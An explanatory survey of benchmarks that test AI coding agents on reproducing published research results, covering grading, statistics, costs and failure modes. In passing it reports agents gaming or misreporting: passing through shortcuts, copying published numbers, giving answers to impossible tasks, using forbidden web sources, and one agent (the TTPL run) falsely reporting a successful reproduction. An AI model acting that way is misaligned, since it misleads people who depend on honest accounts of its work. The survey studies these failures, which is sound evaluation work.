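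GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1 in Codex CLI, nearly twice its DeployBench score. The age of the code explains little of this gap, since the model solved only 53.7% of the DeployBench tasks from 2020 or later. The bare machines and the different scaffold probably explain more. CORE-Bench also requires a particular number as the answer, so an agent that has run only a toy example has evidence that it isn't finished.

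## Rerunning released code to recover published results

Once the environment works, an agent still has to run the right part of the code and find the right number in its output. CORE-Bench tests every step from installing packages to reporting the number. Between September 2024 and December 2025, agents went from failing most of its hardest tasks to solving nearly all of them, though part of the improvement came from corrections to the test.

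### How CORE-Bench works

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, all with code in Python or R. They took the papers from CodeOcean, where authors publish their code as capsules that already run. They ran each capsule and wrote between one and eight questions about its results, 181 in total. One answer is a neural network's test accuracy after a certain stage of training, and another is a correlation shown in a plot of indoor air quality. For leafnet, an answer could be the accuracy that evaluate.py prints. An agent succeeds on a paper only if it answers every question about it correctly, and at least one of those questions is hard to answer by guessing.

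Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. At the easy level, the agent gets the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile, which the program Docker uses to build the environment. At the hard level, it gets the README, the code and the data, so it must install the packages and work out which command to run. The team developed its own agent on half of the papers and tested it on the other 45.

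Some programs print a slightly different number each time. The team therefore ran every capsule three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, it is:

```
m ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3)
```

Suppose three training runs of leafnet gave accuracies of 91.2%, 91.4% and 91.6%. Then the mean m is 91.4, the standard deviation s is 0.2, and the grader accepts anything from 90.4% to 92.4%. The interval is wide because three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the rest, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number, which later caused problems.

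The grader compares the agent's answer with the code's own output, even if the paper prints a different number. A pass therefore means that the agent ran the code properly, but the paper could still be wrong.

### From 21% to 95%

In September 2024, the best agent was the team's own CORE-Agent with GPT-4o. It passed 60.0% of the easy tasks, 57.8% of the medium ones and 21.5% of the hard ones. The small drop from easy to medium suggests that GPT-4o could run a prepared command but lost most of its points when it had to build the environment itself. It often tried to install the same library repeatedly. On the development papers, raising the budget limit from $4 to $10 per task only increased its score at the hard level from 26% to 31%.

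*SUPER*, which came out the same month, found similar limits. The best agent, GPT-4o in a scaffold called SWE-agent, scored 16.3% on the 45 main tasks. *SUPER* also split its experts' solutions into 152 smaller problems, such as fixing one crash or loading one dataset, and the same agent solved 46.1% of these. Agents did best when they had a specific error message to react to. They solved 54% of dependency problems but only 27% of data setup problems, where they often invented arguments for a script without reading it. Whether a script ran without an error matched whether the answer was correct in only 69% of cases.

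The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, records what happened next on the hard level's 45 test papers:

| Model and release date | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | CORE-Agent | 21.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | CORE-Agent | 35.6% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | CORE-Agent | 51.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Code | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CORE-Agent | 42.2% |
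| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Code | 77.8% |
| The same run after corrections | Claude Code | 95.5% |

The GPT-4o score comes from Siegel and colleagues.

The last two rows come from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and noticed that the grader was rejecting good answers. The benchmark's makers spent three days checking and found faults in nine tasks. One task needed a dataset whose link no longer worked. In others, the accepted interval was a single number, so the grader rejected an answer over a tiny rounding difference, or the question was unclear and the grader rejected a valid reading of it. On 3 December 2025 they posted *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which reports only two remaining failures.

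The score rose from 42% to 95% in about a week with the same model. The new scaffold accounted for two thirds of the gain and the corrections for the rest. The leaderboard is therefore a poor record of when models became able to do the work. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, never scored above 26.7% on the leaderboard, but it solved 84.6% of the corrected version in Codex CLI in 2026. The newer scaffold and the corrected tasks explain some of that difference, but models could probably do most of this work well before anyone declared the benchmark solved.

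### What stronger agents exposed

Nadgir and colleagues then searched all 45 test tasks for faults. They found errors in 15 and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had at least one fault.

Seven of the 15 tasks with errors had grading rules that were too strict. Four were impossible to solve, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong stored answer, which gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. Some faults had escaped the original checks by chance. For one task, the three runs during construction had all given the same answer. After several agents failed it without any visible mistake, the team ran the script twice more and found that the answer could vary between runs.

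An agent can sometimes use a shortcut to get the right answer without reproducing anything. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting package matplotlib assigns its colours in a fixed order. Another question asked for a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a data file included in the capsule.

Graders that rejected correct answers and shortcuts that agents could exploit were both hard to notice when agents were weak. In 2024 most attempts failed while installing packages, so few got far enough to expose either problem. A few unfair failures are also hard to spot when an agent fails 35 of 45 tasks, but someone can read every failed trajectory when there are only ten.

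Nadgir and colleagues reviewed the trajectories using Docent, a tool in which a language model checks each one against a written rubric. For failed tasks, the model checked whether the agent had actually solved the problem. For passed tasks, it checked whether the agent had run the paper's code and computed the answer properly. For all tasks, it checked whether the agent could have read the answer from a file that existed before the run. The team then read every failed or flagged trajectory by hand. They corrected the question or the grading if an agent had done everything properly and still failed, and removed the task if an agent had passed by guessing or by using an existing file. They let a pass stand if the agent had run only the part of the code that the question needed.

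CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks. It drops 16 of the original tasks, edits 15 and adds ten new ones. Its grader allows for tiny rounding differences, unrounded values where the stored answer is rounded, and more than one answer to a few ambiguous questions. Scores stayed high, with the best agents solving 38 or all 39 tasks, so shortcuts explain little of the earlier success.

Developers might still have tuned their agents to the kinds of papers in the original benchmark. To test for this, the team built a second suite, CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 versions of Codex CLI that differed in model, reasoning effort and number of sub-agents. Scores ranged from 84.2% to 100%, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning effort) solved all 19 tasks.

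These scores may be slightly too high. In the last round of checks, the team examined the tasks that these same agents had failed and removed five as faulty. Removing faulty tasks is right, but checking only failures tends to raise the scores, because undeserved passes still count.

### What 38 out of 39 establishes

An agent that solves 38 of 39 tasks scores 97.4%. Its score could easily have been different on another 39 papers of the same kind, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The standard formula works badly for scores this close to 100%. Here it gives a range of 92.5% to 102.4%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. Nadgir and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which never goes above 100%.

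Call the agent's true success rate on such papers p. Over n tasks, the observed share q will differ from p by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed share lies within z standard deviations, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. To find its two ends, we solve this equation for p:

```
(q − p)² = z² · p(1 − p) / n
```

It is a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are:

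```
p = [ q + z²/2n ± z · √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

With q = 38/39 = 0.97436 and n = 39, this becomes:

```
p = (0.97436 + 0.04925 ± 0.06990) / 1.09850
  = 0.868 and 0.995
```

The interval runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so the agent could fail anywhere from one such paper in 200 to about one in eight. That difference matters to a user who plans to rerun a thousand papers, but 39 tasks are too few to narrow the range. Even a perfect 39 out of 39 has a lower limit of 91.0%, and 37 out of 39 gives 83.1% to 98.6%. These ranges overlap so much that the test cannot rank the leading agents.

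The interval also accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. It applies to future papers only if they resemble those in the benchmark, and a user's own papers may be much messier.

### Repeated runs, stated confidence and cost

The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, as Liu and Han's reruns showed. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on the hard level, and it solved 14 of the 45 tasks at least once but only four in all three runs.

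*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on a much larger scale. The study ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setup, and collected 60,000 trajectories. The scores of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Half of the runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model should always choose the most likely next token. Scores still varied at this setting, partly because the computers that run these models round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

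Small differences near the start grow as the agent continues. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same bug were identical for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

Someone who wants to show that one agent beats another must therefore run both several times. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference, the usual formula for the number of runs per agent is:

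```
runs = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²
```

That many runs of each agent gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ = 1.5 points, the study's median, detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs of each agent and a one-point gain takes 36.

The models in that study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and agents near 100% have less room to vary. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents in Codex CLI, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each on CORE-Bench v1.1. The more accurate agents were also more consistent in which tasks they passed and how many tokens they used. Their consistency in tasks passed is partly arithmetic, since an agent that passes nearly every task must pass nearly the same ones each time.

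After each of these runs, the team asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. The agents' confidence averaged 32.1%, although they passed 93% of the time. None of the five seemed to tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing would, so for now a user can't rely on confidence to decide which answers to check and has to look at the work itself. The agents were less confident after more failed commands, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. The lack of a relationship makes sense for setup work, where an agent may hit a dozen errors before reaching a correct result.

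Agents with the same accuracy can still differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Token counts would have been a poor predictor of cost across all the agents, because prices differ between providers and some scaffolds reuse cached text much more than others. Costs have also fallen quickly. On the original hard level, Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent cost $412 for the whole test and passed 51%, while Opus 4.5 in Claude Code cost $87 and passed 78% before corrections. Neither amount accounts for caching discounts.

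### A larger test in the social sciences

CORE-Bench includes only 28 social science papers, all from CodeOcean. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, with 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that were the same every time. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because the data was unavailable, and the correct answer was to report this. The agents had no web access, and the researchers had removed result files and identifying details from the folders.

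The study compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with Codex CLI, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Each score is an average of three runs:

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks where the agent could not get the code to produce an answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Tasks correct when the agent also had the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% |
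| Impossible tasks recognised without the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised with the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The second row is lower than the first because a paper has about four tasks and counts as fully right only if all of them are right. If mistakes fell at random, Claude Code would get about 76% of papers fully right, close to its actual 78%, but Codex CLI would get only about 14%, far below its actual 35.8%. Codex CLI's mistakes must therefore cluster in certain papers, as they would if a missing R package or a hard-coded path made it fail every task in a paper.

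Codex CLI's low score is surprising because it solved 38 of 39 tasks on CORE-Bench v1.1 with the same model. The prompt seems to explain much of the low score. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, reports that Codex CLI scored only 47.2% with the prompt written for Claude Code, and 62.1% after the team added advice on fixing packages and paths. In another experiment, the team gave the agents the paper and told them to look for defensible analyses that came closest to its results. The share of tasks on which Codex CLI produced no answer fell from 17.8% to 0.5%, compared with 12.2% when it had the paper but the ordinary prompt. Some of the extra answers may have been copied from the paper. Still, Codex CLI had probably given up on a lot of code that it could have run, so the 31-point gap reflects this particular setup more than it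 reflects the two models.

The impossible tasks show a danger in giving an agent the paper. Without it, both agents always recognised that the data was missing, although the questions made this easier, since the team's published example offers "No Data" as a possible answer. With the paper, Claude Code gave a number in about a third of these cases, apparently taken from the text. When the prompt asked for results close to the published ones, the two agents recognised 70% and 60% of the impossible tasks. There were only ten such tasks, so the percentages are rough, but anyone who wants an independent check should probably withhold the paper until the agent has reported its result.

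A model might also have memorised the published results during training. In one of two checks for this, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to name each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymised files. Claude Code got all four right for 11.1% of the papers and Codex CLI for none. But Claude Code gave the exact title of ten of the 54 papers, which seems hard to work out from code alone, so it probably recognised some of the papers.

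Their second check is more convincing. They compared scores on papers published before each model's training data ended with scores on papers published afterward, which the model cannot have seen in published form. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the earlier papers and 96.2% on the later ones, and Codex CLI scored 62.9% and 62.5%. The pattern was similar when the team used the dates preprints first appeared. If the agents had relied heavily on remembering the papers, their scores should have dropped on the later ones.

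### Papers with working code

Each of these tests leaves out most papers whose code does not run. Siegel and colleagues started from 5,090 capsules and kept 90. They filtered by field and language, and required a README, clearly labelled results, a running time under 45 minutes and a fairly simple command that reproduced the results on their machine. Alizadeh and colleagues dropped papers whose code did not produce at least two of the published figures or tables. *SUPER* discarded tasks if the expert's solution would not run in its test environment, for example because it needed a different version of Python.

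This filter is useful because, without it, a failure could be the fault of either the agent or the released code, and the score would mix the two. But with the filter, a score of 97% means only that an agent can nearly always rerun code that a person has already rerun. It isn't the share of all published papers whose results an agent can recover, because many papers come with broken code or none. An agent could repair some of the broken code, but these benchmarks don't measure how much.

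*REPRO-Bench* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It gives an agent the paper and code for each of 112 social science papers and has it rate how well the main findings reproduce, from 1 to 4. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the benchmark deliberately includes papers that reproduce well and papers that reproduce badly. The best agent in 2025 gave the right score 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. That agent predates the ones that solved CORE-Bench, so the result is out of date as a measure of ability. But a rating of how well findings reproduce is closer to what a journal or a sceptical reader needs to know.

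A randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues of people working with GPT-5.4 provides a small amount of newer evidence. It used 20 papers and did not limit them to those with confirmed results. In 18 of 25 sessions with the agent, the result matched the published number.

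## Writing the code that a paper leaves out

An agent that works without the original code has to guess whatever the paper leaves out, such as how leafnet's photographs were augmented. A formula for the error that training should reduce may also not specify whether to add up or average the errors in a batch of photographs. The two versions need different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, but both will run.

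### One missing function or several

The AutoExperiment benchmark, from *From Reproduction to Replication*, varies how much of the code an agent must write. It uses four machine learning papers and 85 functions that their experiments need to run. The functions average 26 lines, and each task removes between one and five of them. The agent gets the paper, the rest of the repository, a working environment and the exact commands for the experiments. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. The agent must match about six results when one function is missing and about twelve when five are.

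The pass rates date from June 2025:

| Missing functions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 2.1% |

With five functions missing, most models passed almost no tasks.

Much of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If an agent writes one function correctly 36.5% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will get two right 13.3% of the time (0.365²) and five right 0.6% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 9.6% is a little below 13.3%, so writing two functions that must work together seems to add a little difficulty. By the same calculation, a stronger agent that gets 95% of single functions right would complete 77% of the tasks with five missing.

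When only one function was missing, having the paper barely helped GPT-4o. It could often infer the function from the surrounding code, so it passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. The paper became more useful as more functions were missing, and with four missing, GPT-4o passed no tasks without the paper.

The ability to run the code and react to the result mattered much more. GPT-4o passed only 8.3% of tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When agents could choose their own steps, their first attempt still crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs the agent got crashed code to run, but in only 18.6% of runs was the repaired code also correct, so more than a third of the repaired programs gave wrong results.

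### What the models of 2025 got wrong

In *LMR-BENCH*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted such mistakes by cause. They created 28 tasks by removing functions from the repositories of 23 papers on language processing, and told the agent what each function should take in and return. They graded each answer by running the new function on about three inputs and comparing its outputs with those of the original. They did not rerun the papers' experiments. With the OpenHands scaffold, o4-mini passed ten of the 28, GPT-4.1 nine and GPT-4o seven.

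An incomplete understanding of the method caused 43.1% of errors, the largest share. The agent would grasp the general idea but leave out details that the text only implied, such as when a procedure should stop or which values it should start from. Another 27.6% were ordinary programming faults, including syntax errors and inputs that the code didn't handle. In 13.8% of cases the agent missed a constant or helper function in another file, and in 10.3% it worked from a garbled copy of the paper, usually because text extraction had dropped symbols from a formula. The remaining 5.2% came from attempts that triggered the model's safety rules or confused it about the task. Better tools can fix garbled formulas and missed files, but errors from incomplete understanding will probably persist longer because some of the missing details may not be in the paper.

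When Yan and colleagues gave o4-mini only the paper and the instructions, without the repository, it passed eleven tasks instead of ten. In AutoExperiment, by contrast, the agent could do without the paper. Apparently either the paper or the repository contains enough information to write a single missing function, so these tests are a poor guide to how well an agent can write a whole project.

### How PaperBench grades a whole paper

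*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, without giving them the papers' repositories. The agent gets a paper and an addendum in which its authors clarify unstated details, so it has less to guess than someone working from the paper alone. It must write a repository with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments. It may search the web but not open the authors' code or anyone else's reimplementation. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave ten of the 646 runs a score of zero.

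After the agent finishes, the team copies its repository to a fresh machine with one graphics card and runs reproduce.sh there. This separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. A model judge then grades the attempt against a rubric the team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items, each graded pass or fail. Some items cover only whether the code looks correct, some whether a certain experiment ran, and some whether its result matches the paper.

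Each rubric is a tree, with these items at the ends of the branches. Every other node in the tree gets the weighted mean of the scores directly below it, where the weights reflect how important each part is to the paper:

```
score = (w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)
```

A very small rubric for leafnet might look like this:

```
leafnet reproduced
  method code (weight 3)                      2/3
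      data loader resizes to 224 pixels       pass
      network matches the description         pass
      training follows the stated schedule    fail
  execution (weight 1)
      training ran to the end                 fail
  results (weight 1)
      accuracy is close to 91.4%              fail

total = (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4
```

This attempt scores 40%, although it never trained a network and produced no accuracy figure. Replication means matching a paper's results, but Starace and colleagues also gave credit for code and execution so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean the agent reproduced 40% of the findings. The papers' original code would often score below 100% too, because the repositories are incomplete or contain bugs.

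### Agents and people in 2025

The team ran six models on all 20 papers, three times each, for up to 12 hours per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four scored 6.0% or less. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, treating the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. The agents' reproduce.sh scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few trained a model for long.

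In a second scaffold, the team removed the option to stop early and told the models to work in small steps. With these changes, o1's score rose to 24.4% and o3-mini's rose from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%. As with rerunning, these early scores depended heavily on how well the scaffold suited the model.

For comparison, the team hired eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. In a longer run, o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely moved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because their score is the best of three attempts at each paper while o1's is an average, and because they could use AI assistants. Even with these advantages they scored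 only 41.4%, which shows that PaperBench rubrics are hard to satisfy.

### What the scores above 90% measure

By August 2026 the published scores were far higher. Alibaba's Qwen team lists PaperBench scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max and 64.8% for its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, on the newer model's page. The same page lists 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 80.3% for Opus 4.8.

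According to a footnote, these scores come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that doesn't involve running the agent's code. The judge reads the code and grades only the items about whether it looks correct. The leafnet attempt above would score 67% on Code-Dev, compared with 40% on the full test. The 63.5% that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored in early 2026 is also a Code-Dev score. The right baseline for all these scores is therefore o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, not the 21.0% from the full test.

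The rise from 43.4% to 93.0% is still large, and agents have plainly become much better at turning a paper into code that looks right. But some of the gain may have other causes. Qwen used Opus 4.6 as the judge, while Starace and colleagues used o3-mini, and two judges can score the same code differently. Contamination is also more likely now, because the original code for almost all of the 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned from it during training.

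It is hard to say what 93.0% on Code-Dev would become on the full test. For o1, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so one explained less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The best-fitting line was:

```
full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05
```

On this line, 93% corresponds to about 47%, but the line describes a single model from 2024 that could rarely get its experiments to work. The drop between writing the code and running it would probably be smaller for a newer agent that debugs well.

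OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) uses a different subset, ten papers chosen because each needs less than 10 GB of outside data. It reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did better on them than any earlier OpenAI model. These results can't be compared directly with an average over all 20 papers.

### Partial credit and complete reproductions

Two tests from 2026 measure how often an agent completely reproduces a result, using papers from outside machine learning. One of them, *PRBench* (March 2026), covers physics. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, scored 34% overall. The agents were fairly good at understanding the methods and following instructions, but their scores for matching the papers' numbers were mostly below 20%. No agent got all the way from the paper to correct numbers on any task.

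*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), published by UniPat AI in October, tests newer models on a larger set of 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. The agent gets the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the field's specialist software. Experts first carried out each reproduction, so every task is possible. As in the full PaperBench, graders rerun the agent's work from scratch and score the results with a weighted rubric. A task counts as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%.

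GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the best average score, 59.08%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents in the study achieved a full reproduction. Agents often built a suitable model and ran it, then failed to show that the output supported the paper's claim. In these fields, a simulation can finish normally and produce believable numbers for the wrong physical system.

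Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 93.0% on Code-Dev, was one of the ten agents and averaged less than 60% here. Part of that gap must come from the unfamiliar software, and these results don't establish how the model would do on the full PaperBench. They do show that an agent's average rubric score can be far from the share of papers it reproduces.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that every agent it tested scored lower on more recent papers. Each agent had 60 minutes and one graphics card per task, and Opus 4.8 did best among the standard coding agents. Papers on language models were the hardest, and those on classical machine learning and statistics the easiest. The study suggests two explanations for the lower scores on recent papers: training data contains less about recent work, and recent experiments need more computing power, so an agent has to work out how to shrink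 them. If scores generally fall for newer papers, a benchmark of 2024 papers will overstate how well agents handle a paper from this month.

### Social science papers with the data supplied

Agents do much better when they have the original data and a clear list of numbers to produce. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 economics and political science papers whose results human checkers had already reproduced with the original code. The agents saw neither the papers nor the code, because in early trials agents that could see the results often copied them. They got the data, a description of the methods that a language model had extracted from each paper, and the paper's tables with every number blanked out. They wrote Python programs to fill in the tables. None of the original code was in Python, so an agent that had memorized some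 of it would have had to translate it.

Most of the important numbers in these tables are regression coefficients. A coefficient estimates how much an outcome, such as voter turnout, changes with some factor, such as income, and its standard error measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The coefficients from the best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, had the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing a positive sign. Over 80% of the agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.

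These percentages leave out the coefficients that an agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to fill in, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the total. The 1.96 rule also accepts large errors. If a paper reports a coefficient of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0, any answer between about 0 and 4 is close enough. Kohler and colleagues therefore also graded each number by its percentage error, with an A for up to 2% and a B for up to 20%, and averaged the grades within each paper. No agent averaged an A on more than about a fifth of the papers, or a B or better on more than 63%.

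The scaffold again made a large difference. GPT-5.4 did better in Codex CLI than in OpenCode on CORE-Bench v1.1, but here it did better in OpenCode, where it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other setups and cost the most. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model got only 75% of the signs right. Extra reading and checking may help more when the agent has to work out the analysis itself.

Kohler and colleagues then had a model compare the agents' code with the original code to find out why results differed. The most common cause was that the paper had described the analysis incompletely or incorrectly. In one case, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper didn't say which number meant Democrats. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 and was right. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a common test value in regression,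 without saying which of several versions it used. The agent that used a version from standard software got a D for that table, and the one that worked out the correct version by hand got a B.

These causes are only roughly known. When people checked a sample, they agreed that 49 of 53 differences were real but confirmed the model's explanation for only 33 of the 49. Memorised results don't seem to explain the agents' success. Two agents did slightly better on five papers published after their training data ended than on five published before, though ten papers are too few to rule out a small effect from memorisation.

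Ambiguous papers also make a single attempt unreliable. The team ran two agents three times each on 20 of the papers. For more than 80% of the tables, the grades differed by at most one letter between runs. But when the same agent computed the same coefficient twice, the two values were more than 1.96 standard errors apart in 25 to 32% of comparisons. Someone who needs a particular number should have the agent reimplement the analysis several times and check any step where the programs differ. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since an agent may make the same wrong assumption every time.

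## Reproducing a recent paper from whatever its authors released

Among earlier benchmarks, CORE-Bench gives agents code that already runs, and PaperBench withholds code even when it is public. But someone checking a new paper has to work with whatever its authors released. RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, puts agents in that position with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025.

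### One task from start to verdict

Reproducing every result in a paper could take a huge amount of computing, so the team chose one result per paper, from the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports the main claim. The team set this target, the rule for deciding whether an agent's result matched it, and a limit on computing time before any agent started.

One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting CLIP, which matches images with text, to a new task. SharpZO tunes CLIP's prompt using the model's outputs, without the gradient calculations of ordinary training. The target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a public collection of satellite photographs in ten classes, after tuning on 16 labelled photographs per class.

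SharpZO is in RECLAIM's Run tier, with 33 other papers, because its code, the photographs and CLIP's weights are all available. The agent still has to do SharpZO's short tuning run. The 33 papers in the Retrain tier lack the weights, and the 33 in the Reimplement tier lack the code but use public data.

The agent gets the paper's source text, any supplement, links to the released files and the 79.42% target. It has to search the paper for the settings that produced the target. It starts on a Linux system without PyTorch and can take up to 300 steps. For SharpZO it may use 8 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics card). SharpZO reports a run of 12.7 minutes on an older card, equivalent to about 0.07 H100-hours, so the limit is far more than the agent needs. Papers that need more computation have limits of 32 or 96 H100-hours.

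For 62 of the 100 papers, including SharpZO, the target is a single value. The agent's result must fall within the margin stated in the paper or, if there is none, within 5% of the target. For SharpZO, that means between 75.4% and 83.4%. Most of the other targets only require the method to beat a baseline or pass a threshold.

A model judge then traces the agent's number to the command that produced it and scores the run from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as reproduced. A SharpZO result of 78% from a single run would score 9, or 10 if the agent had fixed the random seed or averaged several runs. If the authors' script gave 74%, the agent would score 7, which counts as a partial reproduction. An agent that copied the 79.42% from the paper would score 0.

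In a run on another Run-tier paper, an agent missed a result it could have reproduced. The paper presents TTPL, a method for finding short routes through thousands of points. The target was a gap of 3.25% from the best route, with an option called MVDF turned off. Qwen3.6-27B ran the released script with the option on and then off, and got 2.86% both times. It worked out that the script treats any text after the option's name as "on", including the word "False". One step later it wrote that the option was off, and it reported a successful reproduction. The paper's table gives 2.86% for the version with MVDF on. The judge gave the run a 6 because the agent had never measured the version it was asked for. The agent had used 44 steps and 0.4 of its 8 hours.

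### How often the agents succeeded

Salunkhe and colleagues ran four models once on each paper, in the same simple scaffold:

| Model | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10 |

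The best rates were therefore 41%, 27% and 15%, and the agents reproduced the target in 73 of 400 attempts.

The study left out all Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates do not measure what the best agents can do. No person attempted the same papers on the same machines, so nobody knows how many of the 100 targets a skilled researcher would have hit. The machines had ARM processors, and some packages have no ready-made version for ARM, which caused five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight build failures in the Run tier.

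Missing code clearly made the task harder, and all four models did worst in the Reimplement tier. Missing weights made less difference than the best success rates suggest. The four models combined succeeded 23% of the time in the Run tier and 22% in the Retrain tier. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did noticeably worse without the weights, and its drop from 14 papers to 9 could easily be chance. The Retrain tier may also have been easier than retraining usually is, because it includes several small simulations that need almost no GPU time.

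The models differed more in how many papers they reproduced at least partially than in how many they reproduced fully. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 22 of 33 papers at least partially, 9 of them fully, while MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 9 at least partially, 5 of them fully.

### Where the other attempts went wrong

A language model read each transcript and gave the run one main label:

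| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Wrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong weights or data | 38 |
| Ran the code but stopped before it gave a result | 31 |
| Lost most of the run to installation problems | 24 |
| Never started the experiment | 13 |
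| Reported a number that came with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The table has 72 reproductions instead of 73 because one successful run has a different label.

The 76 near misses are hard to interpret because the agent may have made a small mistake, its run may have been unlucky, or the published number may be wrong. Telling these apart would take repeated runs by people who know the method, and the study had no such runs.

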